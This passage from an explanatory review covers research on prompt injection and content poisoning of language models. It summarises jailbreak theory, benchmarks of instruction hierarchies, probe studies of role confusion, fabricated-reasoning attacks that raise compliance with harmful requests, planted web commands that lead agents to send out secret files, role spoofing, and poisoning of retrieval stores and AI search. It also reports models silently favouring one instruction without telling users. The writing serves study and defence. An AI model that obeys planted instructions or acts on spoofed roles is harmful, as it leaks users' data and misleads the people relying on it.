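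The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Anyone can write a probability distribution as a mixture, but the theorem also requires a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful sentence keeps some probability in every model, but that is not enough to meet this requirement. If a model gave harmful sentences a tiny probability after every prompt, it would contain no such bad component and the theorem would not apply to it.

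Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. They could not extract a real bad component, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable as a stand-in. They estimated β at between 5 and 20 and log 1/α at between 18 and 30, so each sentence carried far more evidence than in the toy case, but the bad component started with far less weight. The fitted values predicted a change after about three sentences, and the original model turned disagreeable within a few sentences generated by the copy. A default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

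They also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. From this they conjecture that such training may make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

Later work supports the general picture but not the steady doubling. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist might. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer in character stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. A formula that treats the examples as evidence about which character is speaking predicted results it had not been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of questions.

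In that formula, however, evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits a similar model to LLMs learning a hidden structure from their context, explains the slowdown by correlation between observations: a tenth similar example tells the model less than the first. Writing b for the logarithm of the starting odds, g for the strength of the evidence and r for the discount, the log-odds after n examples are

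b + g × n^(1 − r)

When r is zero, this is the toy case. If r were one half, the number of doublings would grow only as the square root of the number of sentences, and the attacker in the toy case would need 100 sentences to reach 51% and 400 to reach 99.9%.

Whether models reason in this way over ordinary text is a separate question. A 2022 proof by Xie and colleagues is often cited for the idea that models weigh evidence when they learn from a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof covers a predictor trained on an artificial mixture of simple statistical processes, not arbitrary prompts in natural language. The toy case is best read as an illustration of how a rare behaviour can become common, not as an estimate of how many sentences an attacker needs.

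### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft, to language models. They call an output reachable from a given text if some added input makes the model produce it. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose its top-scoring token. Then they searched for prefixes of at most ten tokens that would make the model produce a particular next token, using Wikipedia passages and three models: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

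| Target token | How often the search reached it |
|---|---|
| The word that actually came next in the passage (5,000 cases) | At least 97%, in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model itself rated most likely (25 passages) | At least 85%, in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, likely to unlikely | 46%, in Falcon-7b |

Among the unlikely tokens that the search reached, a lower rank did not mean a longer prefix, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer added tokens. An output's low probability before an attack is therefore poor evidence that nobody can produce it. The search's 54% failure rate is ambiguous, because a failed search may have missed a prefix that exists.

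Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what added input can do. For a single attention layer, they derived a condition under which no added input of k tokens can produce a given result. The condition is that the existing text pulls the layer's output further from the target than the added tokens can offset, and the bound on what they can offset grows in proportion to k. A longer input therefore shrinks the set of results that the theorem rules out, as *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, points out.

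These measurements date from 2023 and concern one token at a time, on models that are small and old by current standards. Making a model emit a particular word is much easier than making it carry out a particular task over many steps. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs, chatbots and models with tools to future work.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested something closer to ordinary use and found control "surprisingly fragile". They asked three small models to write stories at a set level of formality, with up to five rounds of feedback. A model counted as controllable if requests could produce every level of formality from at least 90% of the starting conversations. No model passed without examples. With five examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B passed, but SmolLM3-3B still failed. Larger Qwen models were easier to control, but even the 14-billion-weight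 version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random output.

The two studies fit together because they measure different things. Bhargava and colleagues searched for any string, including nonsense, that worked on one known text. Cheng and colleagues tested whether plain requests gave the intended result from many starting points. An attacker who can read the whole context and retry is in the situation Bhargava and colleagues studied. Someone who plants text on a web page has a harder task than either study set. One fixed text must work in conversations the attacker has never read, so influencing the output is much easier than controlling it.

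### From existence to a working attack

These results concern whether a steering input exists, and finding one can be hard. The proof by Wolf and colleagues builds its prompts by sampling from the bad component, which no outsider can do, so in practice they used a retrained copy of an open model instead. For prefixes of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used a search method that needs the model's gradients, which show how each change to the input would alter the output. Companies that keep their weights private do not release these gradients. Neither paper shows that attacks in plain language are hard to find without such access, and Goodside needed none in 2022.

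Both papers also assume that the model's weights are fixed. Further training can stop a prompt from working, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues then guarantees another effective prompt only if the retrained model still contains a persistent bad component. They acknowledge that limiting prompt length could also help, since their guarantee requires a long enough prompt.

Nor do the two papers consider a filter in front of the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study one kind, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that no wrapper can do all of the following:

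- give similar rewrites to similar prompts
- leave every safe prompt unchanged
- make every output safe

The proof works by considering a prompt that changes gradually from safe to dangerous. The wrapper does not change safe prompts. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it also cannot change the prompt at the threshold, so at least one borderline prompt passes through unchanged.

A computer has checked the proof, but the result is narrow. A single prompt at the threshold is a minor failure, and the stronger version, in which a whole region of dangerous prompts gets through, requires the danger to rise steeply near the threshold. Real text also changes in discrete steps, one token at a time. For that case, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must sometimes rewrite two different prompts as the same text. A filter that replaces every suspicious prompt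 with the same harmless one does this by design. The researchers say their results do not rule out defense through better training, different architectures, blocklists or checks on the output.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some models for which any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result therefore rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model, but how well filters protect the models people actually use has to be measured.

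### The same sensitivity makes models useful

People use LLMs because the input can change what they do, so making models less sensitive to their input would also make them less useful. Alongside the unpleasant characters, the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues included a harmless task in which the model sorted financial sentences into positive, neutral and negative. The researchers had swapped the labels around, so the model could learn their new meanings only from the examples in its context. Its accuracy followed the same kind of curve as its shift into a harmful character. A user who teaches a model an unusual filing system and an attacker who persuades it to break its rules both rely on this capacity to learn from a prompt.

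The trade-off has limits, because a model does not need to be equally sensitive to its input in everything it does. A passage has to determine its own translation, but it need not determine whether the assistant sends an email. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover systems in which a separate program, outside the model's control, decides which tools may run. In such a system, a stranger's text can still spoil the translation, but it cannot authorize the model to use the mailbox.

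## Experiments on how models judge who is speaking

Some researchers test whether models respect role tags by putting conflicting instructions under different tags and counting how often the model follows each one. Others examine the numbers inside the network to find out which role the model assigns to a passage, regardless of its tag. Both kinds of experiment show that models often rely on cues that anyone can imitate, but their results differ on how many successful attacks those cues explain.

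### How often models follow the ranking

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to follow a ranking of roles. It compared this training with a baseline system message that spelled out the ranking and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Training on examples of conflicting instructions made the model much more robust than the system message did, and combining the two sometimes helped further.

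In early tests, models usually did not follow the ranking. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, put a formatting rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message, for example at least ten sentences against fewer than five. A program checked which rule each response met. Six models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system message's rule in only 10% to 46% of responses. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

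*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, with conflicting instructions in tool results as well as user messages. GPT-4o's average score fell from 92 on the plain tasks to 70 when a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with the task. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 92 to 14.

The best recent models do far better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 2,323 conflict scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. The table shows the share of scenarios in which a model followed the higher-ranked requirement.

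| Model | System message against user | User against text in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The right-hand column is the one relevant to indirect injection. Grok's scores show that a model can obey its developer well and still be easy to redirect through a web page. Models also resisted some injected instructions better than others. On average, they kept to restrictions on disclosing information in 80% of tool scenarios, but kept the language and format of their answers in only 50%. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They built the injections from fixed templates and did not revise them after a failure, so high scores show resistance only to a known set of attacks.

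These scores don't show why a model followed one instruction over another. A system message has a different tag from a user message, but it also comes first and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording fixed and varied the delivery across 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), collecting almost 1.9 million responses. The models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

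The system role gave less protection than its rank implies. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while gpt-oss mostly followed the policy. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 3% of the responses that took a side mentioned or hedged about the conflict, so users would rarely learn of it.

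### Shortcuts that training can teach

Training a model to rank some roles above others can raise its scores without teaching it to use the role tags. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained a GPT-3.5 model on conflicts between roles, then gave it a sentence that cancelled its restrictions. The model should obey this sentence in the system message and ignore it in the user's message. Before training, the model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%. Training had apparently taught it to refuse in response to certain wording, whoever wrote it.

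The team then trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples only, so that it could not memorise attack phrases, but it still learned shortcuts. One was the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed. Another was closeness to the start of the text. In one test, adding general sentences before the developer's key instruction cut the model's rate of resisting an attack from 100% to below 50%.

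Adding training examples that broke a shortcut helped. The model's resistance to one set of hijacking attempts rose from 4% before any training to 33% after the initial training, and to 72% once the examples included swapped roles. But Wang and colleagues expected further shortcuts to appear in any training set, and argued for strengthening the signal that marks each role instead.

### A probe that reads the role of each token

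A model that obeys a stranger's text may have failed to register where the text came from, or it may have registered the source and ignored the ranking. Its output looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the vectors that the network computes for each token. Their tool was a linear probe, a small classifier that takes one such vector, h, and returns a probability for each role r:

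P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

The probe learns w and b from labelled examples, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Because the calculation is simple, a probe that works shows that the network already holds the information in an easily readable form.

Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for the probe, because a user's message has a user tag and also sounds like a user, and the probe could learn either cue. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and placed every passage inside the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its answer. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers excluded the vectors of the tags themselves and added random filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

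They accepted a probe only if it correctly identified roles in held-out web text and in real conversations, which it had not been trained on. Below, a passage's "user score" is the average probability the probe assigns to the user role across the passage's tokens, and likewise for the other roles.

### When style and tag disagree

The main test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, containing the user's questions, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and its answers. The researchers ran three versions of it through the model and measured the same reasoning passages in each.

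| Version of the conversation | Reasoning score of the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything inside a user tag | 85% |

A probe trained only on the effects of tags still identified the reasoning after the tags were removed, so writing in the style of reasoning moves the network's vectors in much the same direction as the reasoning tag does. Even when the reasoning text was inside a user tag, its user score was only 2%.

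An agent that reads web pages faces a different mismatch, where text under a tool tag sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues reproduced this mismatch in four open-weight models, using messages people wrote in 200 real conversations.

| Model | User score under a user tag | User score under a tool tag | Tool score under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
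| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style clearly outweighed the tag in all four models. If the tag alone determined the scores, the user score in the third column would be close to zero and the tool score close to 100%. But the tag did lower the user score by 3 to 12 points and raise the tool score from 5% or less. Ye and colleagues write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the network's internal vectors. The table supports a more limited conclusion, that the boundary exists but is weak.

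For the system role, position mattered more than style. Untagged text at the start of gpt-oss-20b's input had a system score near 100%, while a genuine, correctly tagged system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. This fits the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in a different model. The researchers also tested whether the scores predict obedience, using 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from the work of Geng and colleagues. The ratio of system score to user score predicted whether the user's instruction would win, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length alone. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

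### From confusion to successful attacks

A model is meant to act on the conclusions it reaches in its reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested whether models would give outside text the same authority as their own reasoning if it sounded similar. They sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, none of which complied with more than 4% of them, even with standard jailbreaks. Adding fabricated reasoning raised average compliance to about 60%. The three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52% of requests, and the other three with more than 80%.

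The success of fabricated reasoning depended far more on its style than on the quality of its argument. Text with absurd justifications succeeded about as often as text with plausible ones, at 60% against 63%. When the researchers reworded the text to make the same argument in ordinary prose, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Inside gpt-oss-20b, the fabricated text's reasoning score was 79% before the rewording, higher than the 68% for the model's own reasoning, and 29% afterward.

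The effect also appeared in agents. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a file of secrets. The command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except in gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding fabricated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% in every model.

Most injections do not imitate reasoning, so the team also ran 1,000 trials with an ordinary injected command, varying only the text around it. They measured the command's user score before the model generated anything. The command succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

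Text that claimed to come from the user might be more persuasive regardless of its effect on the internal user score. To control for this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included the role the surrounding text claimed. The user score still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.0, so a rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. In the fitted model, a command surrounded by text that claimed to come from the assistant would succeed about 10% of the time at a user score of zero and 70% of the time at a score of 50%.

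All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights. The attacks also worked on closed models, and on GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2 at rates of 74% to 92%. For those models, the explanation based on internal roles is inferred from their behaviour.

### Whether confusion causes the failure

The rewording experiment is good evidence that style causes attacks to succeed, because it changed the style and kept the argument the same. It is weaker evidence that style works by confusing the model about roles. Rewording changed both the internal score and the success rate, but it could have affected each independently. A direct test of that explanation has to change the model's internal state without changing the text.

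In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B, the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. They then located the direction in the model's internal vectors that separated the two cases. A probe could tell the cases apart with an AUROC of 0.92, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role that had held in the probe's training data. The model therefore represented whether a command was an instruction or material to work on.

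Correcting that representation did little to stop attacks when Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Without intervention, attacks succeeded in 34.6% of one set of trials. Moving the model's vectors back along the general role direction left the rate almost unchanged. A direction calculated from successful and failed attacks in the same setting reduced the rate to 21.2%, but directions like this worked poorly in other settings. If confusion between instructions and data were the whole cause, the general correction should have helped more. But the test is indirect, because Yu and colleagues measured whether the user had authorised a command, while Ye and colleagues measured the effect of role tags.

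Other experiments suggest that a model can register a problem and still go wrong. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that a probe could detect an attack in the early layers of Qwen3-4B, but changing the model's internal state before layer 19 had a negligible effect on whether it complied. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user. A probe could predict which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from surface features such as the type of conflict.

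The direction that best predicted the model's behavior was not the best one for changing it, though. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues pushed the network along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, obedience to the system message rose only from 13% to 16%. Pushing along an average of four directions, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53%. A user score may likewise predict successful attacks only because both have the same cause.

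There is also evidence that tags do more than the probes suggest. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b, one of the models in which Ye and colleagues found style to be dominant, obeyed the developer's rule 20 percentage points more often when the rule was in the system message than when both rules were in the user's message. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) trained probes to recognise hostile text in chat messages and tested them on tool descriptions, then did the reverse. At the deepest layer tested, accuracy fell to 50% in one direction and 55% in the other, which is about chance. The channel seems to change how the network represents hostile text, although tool descriptions and chat messages also differ in style.

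Role confusion is therefore a well-supported contributor to prompt injection, and in gpt-oss-20b it is a strong predictor. Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that models fail to perceive roles correctly, rather than failing to obey them. This claim does not fit models that represent the distinction between roles and then act against it.

### Replies, and tests on newer models

The paper drew quick attention when the researchers published a plain-language version in June 2026. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, called it fascinating in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), and quoted its prediction that defence will remain a game of whack-a-mole until models have "genuine role perception". Simon Willison, writing on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), took the work as confirmation that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted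 input. That is a reasonable reading of the results for the four models probed, but the experiments do not rule out that a model could learn to do so.

In the most direct follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues tested newer models with planted text that imitated both the wording and the formatting of a user's message. They measured how often each model carried out an AgentDojo attacker's task when the user asked for it, and how often when the request arrived in a tool result.

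| Model | User asks | Request planted in a tool result | Planted as a share of asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Some of the tasks are plainly malicious, so models often refused them even when the user asked. For four of the six models, a planted request was about as effective as a real one. In a simpler test, the attacker's tasks were ordinary requests involving things like calendars and email. Planted requests then succeeded more than 95% of the time in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%.

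These results don't necessarily contradict GPT 5.4's 97% resistance in IH-Benchmark, because the tests planted different text. McCauley and colleagues planted instructions that conflicted with the user's task. They used fixed forms, some of which only loosely imitated a message boundary. Edelman and colleagues tried to imitate a user as closely as possible. They also let the attacker put any characters into a tool result, but some real tools filter or alter suspicious characters. An attacker would probably succeed less often against those tools.

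The failure is surprising because a model always has the information it needs to identify the role of any passage. Text inside a message can never produce the special tokens that open one, so a model could look back to the most recent of these tokens. Edelman and colleagues show that a two-layer network can do this. Standard training doesn't require a model to learn this rule, however, because style, formatting and tag almost always agree in ordinary conversations, so a model that infers the role from style gets nearly every training example right.

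Different models rely on different cues. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. These results qualify Ye and colleagues' account, in which style dominates, although they too found that formatting and plain statements about a passage's source could raise its user score.

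Training a model to resist one cue did not stop it from relying on the other. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation formatting. Each copy resisted new attacks of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained on formatting did no better against misleading content. The copy trained on content improved only slightly against a few formatting attacks, with accuracy of at most 36%, and did not improve against imitations of Qwen's own format. As Wang and colleagues had warned, a model trained not to use one shortcut can still rely on another.

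### Probes as detectors

An application knows which role it assigned to a passage, so it can compare that role with the one the network represents internally and flag any mismatch. Ye and colleagues left open whether this works. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted their probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model, used them to test for prompt injection, and obtained AUROC values from 0.63 to 0.82, which are too low for reliable detection.

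Edelman and colleagues did much better by training their probes on whole conversations instead of single messages, and filling the messages with random tokens. These probes separated clean tool results from successful imitations almost perfectly. They outperformed both probes trained directly on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 versions modelled on Ye and colleagues' design.

A simpler detector asks the model who sent each passage. Once the planted text included an instruction to give a false answer, this detector caught almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and a quarter of those on Qwen3.5-27B. The probes still caught them. But a role probe can detect only impersonation, so it would miss an injection that persuades the model without pretending to be anyone. Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions in Claude Opus 5, according to Edelman and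 colleagues.

### Marking data inside the network

Instead of detecting confusion afterwards, several groups have changed the network so that every token carries a mark of its source.

A transformer receives a position number with each token so that it can use word order. These numbers normally continue without a break from the system message into the user's. Wang and colleagues added a fixed gap between the two, so that a system message might occupy positions 0 to 8 while the user's message started several hundred places later. The gap didn't change the order of words within each message, but it gave the model a cue for the boundary that doesn't depend on wording. The researchers report substantial gains in role separation.

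*ASIDE* (2025), the design that Pant and colleagues pointed to as a possible remedy, makes the mark much stronger. It rotates the starting vector of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens alone. In two dimensions, the rotation turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation loses no information and keeps the vector's length the same. The new vector is perpendicular to the old one, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The software applies the rotation, so an attacker who chooses the words still can't control it.

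In tests, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with the rotation separated instructions from data much better than the same models without it, and they were no less useful. Direct and indirect injections both succeeded less often, even though the training included no examples of attacks. The rotation addresses the weakness Ye and colleagues measured, because the network no longer has to infer a token's source from a distant tag.

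Before the rotation can be applied, someone has to decide which tokens are data. This is easy in ASIDE's tests, which its designers deliberately limited to one instruction and one piece of data. It is harder in a long agent session, as the case of the rewritten wiki page shows, and the model's own notes may also mix the user's wishes with text from a web page. The rotation also has to be built in during training, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add it.

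Related designs add a role vector to each token, or process the text from each role in a separate parallel stream. Edelman and colleagues note that the papers on these designs report better resistance to injection, but do not test them against text that imitates a message's formatting. In Edelman and colleagues' own experiments, that attack still worked on the newest models they tried.

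## Experiments on false or slanted content that gives no instructions

A model that identified the source of every passage and never followed instructions from a web page would still use the information on the page. If the page gave the wrong dose of a medicine, the model could repeat it, although the page contained no hidden instructions like those attackers have planted on real sites.

### False documents and correct knowledge

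*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news and facts from Wikipedia. Each question came with a document that contained the answer. The researchers altered that answer by varying amounts and compared each model's reply with the one it gave without the document.

| Model | Followed a false document although its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
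|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

These models corrected most of their mistakes when the document was right, but they also gave up many correct answers when it was wrong. A model that ignored every document would adopt no falsehoods from them, but it would keep all its own mistakes.

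Models accepted small errors more often than large ones. GPT-4o accepted a document that moved a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, but not one that moved it to "Simpsonsopolis". Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. The rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every ten points of extra probability that a model gave its own answer, depending on the subject.

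Jian Xie's team found that leading models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that Longpre and colleagues had swapped names in documents in 2021 and found that models tended to keep to what they had learned in training. Xie's team traced that earlier result to the crude swaps.

### Tests on models of 2026

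Newer models still often repeat false claims from documents they are given. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using only questions that all five reliably answered correctly on their own. They had a model expand a wrong answer into a document resembling an encyclopedia article, with references. In multiple-choice tests, most replies gave the document's false answer, except on an older set of questions whose false claims were blatant. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

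Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned in training. For Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, the reasoning mentioned the conflict substantially more often than the answer did, and many chat products hide the reasoning by default.

The researchers then set more realistic tasks. In one, a user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds to the chest. The attached text recommends draining the space around the lungs, when the patient's signs call for draining fluid from around the heart. As the false documents became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The five models themselves rated how plausible the documents were, so the ratings reflect what convinces models rather than doctors. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do the task when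 the text was meant for official use than when it was for private notes.

A single false sentence can also change a model's answers to medical questions. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one to each of 10,932 questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, usually to the wrong answer that the false sentence supported.

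The apparent source of the false claim made a large difference. Models gave up 18.5% of their correct answers when the claim came from a patient, 65.2% when it was a plain statement, and 69.5% when it resembled a guideline or hospital document. This ranking is sensible, but anyone can write a false claim that sounds like a guideline. Invented exceptions to medical rules did more damage than irrelevant but striking details.

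Models that were more accurate on medical questions were not reliably harder to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without the false sentences, at 83.5%, but 65.0% of its correct answers became wrong when they were added. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3%, and 36.1% of its correct answers became wrong. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly harder to mislead but made both Gemini models easier to mislead.

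Some of the answers counted as newly wrong may have been defensible, because a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers judged that the original answer remained correct in only 84% of a sample of the questions. But panel members found that 34 of 89 replies from three strong models were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm.

*The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, as fact-checkers. They recognised false claims well when the claims came without supporting evidence. When the researchers added fabricated evidence, refined to make it more convincing, the models' accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% of its original level. For example, a model that had been right 90% of the time would drop to between 16% and 51%.

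According to *DenialRAG* (2026), stronger models may better resist a bare false assertion because they check it against their existing knowledge. The paper's planted passages therefore mention the correct answer and give a reason to reject it.

### Being retrieved and being believed

In the experiments above, the researchers handed the false text to the model. An outsider who plants text in a document store or on the web must first get the application to find it. The chance of success is

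P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that both factors could be high. Its attack planted five texts for each target question in a store of millions and succeeded 90% of the time. The size of the store gives little protection, because the model receives only the few passages that best match the question. If an application passes on five passages and the planted ones rank highest, the model receives nothing else. *PoisonedRAG* also tested several defences and found them insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed the attacker only one planted text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks.

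Both attacks require write access to the store, which outsiders often lack, but anyone can post a comment on the open web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. The agents phrased their searches differently each time, but the same Reddit threads and videos kept appearing in the results. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for more than one question.

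The researchers then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the most frequently retrieved page for each topic. Their software inserted the words into the search results before the agent received them, so the live web pages did not change.

| Agent | Searches returned the altered page | Report named the invented entity, if the page was returned | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
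| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The planted words typically made up 0.1% to 3.1% of the text an agent had retrieved. In one case, 12 words added after a Reddit post led an agent to call a nonexistent restaurant in Austin "highly recommended". Believability varied by subject. Depending on the agent, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports whose searches had returned it, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30% for any agent.

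All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models might repeat such text less often. The researchers could not test commercial agents on planted text without posting it publicly, so they counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, which suggests that a company can greatly reduce its exposure to planted text by choosing sources differently.

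### AI search and shopping answers

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested live products. They published articles from ordinary accounts on sites that AI search services often cite, then queried ten services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Doubao, every day for a week. The articles contained invented names and figures so that the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer.

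| Subject of the articles | Services that cited them | Answers citing them, after a service's first citation | Answers repeating the invented details, after that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An opinion on a widely discussed topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages describe only services that had already cited an article. Across all services and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one and 7.5% repeated its details. Services again cited articles without always repeating their claims. This was clearest for the product, which they often cited without mentioning its selling points. Planted text seems to have the most effect when little else has been written on the subject. Liu and colleagues could not confirm that explanation, because the topics also differed in the kind of question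 people would ask.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, one article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to be cited, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. Companies already sell this service as generative engine optimisation. For $14, one vendor placed 13 posts about an invented research method on five sites within half an hour, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its made-up details. The researchers deleted their own articles from the main experiment after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing one until the test ended four days later.

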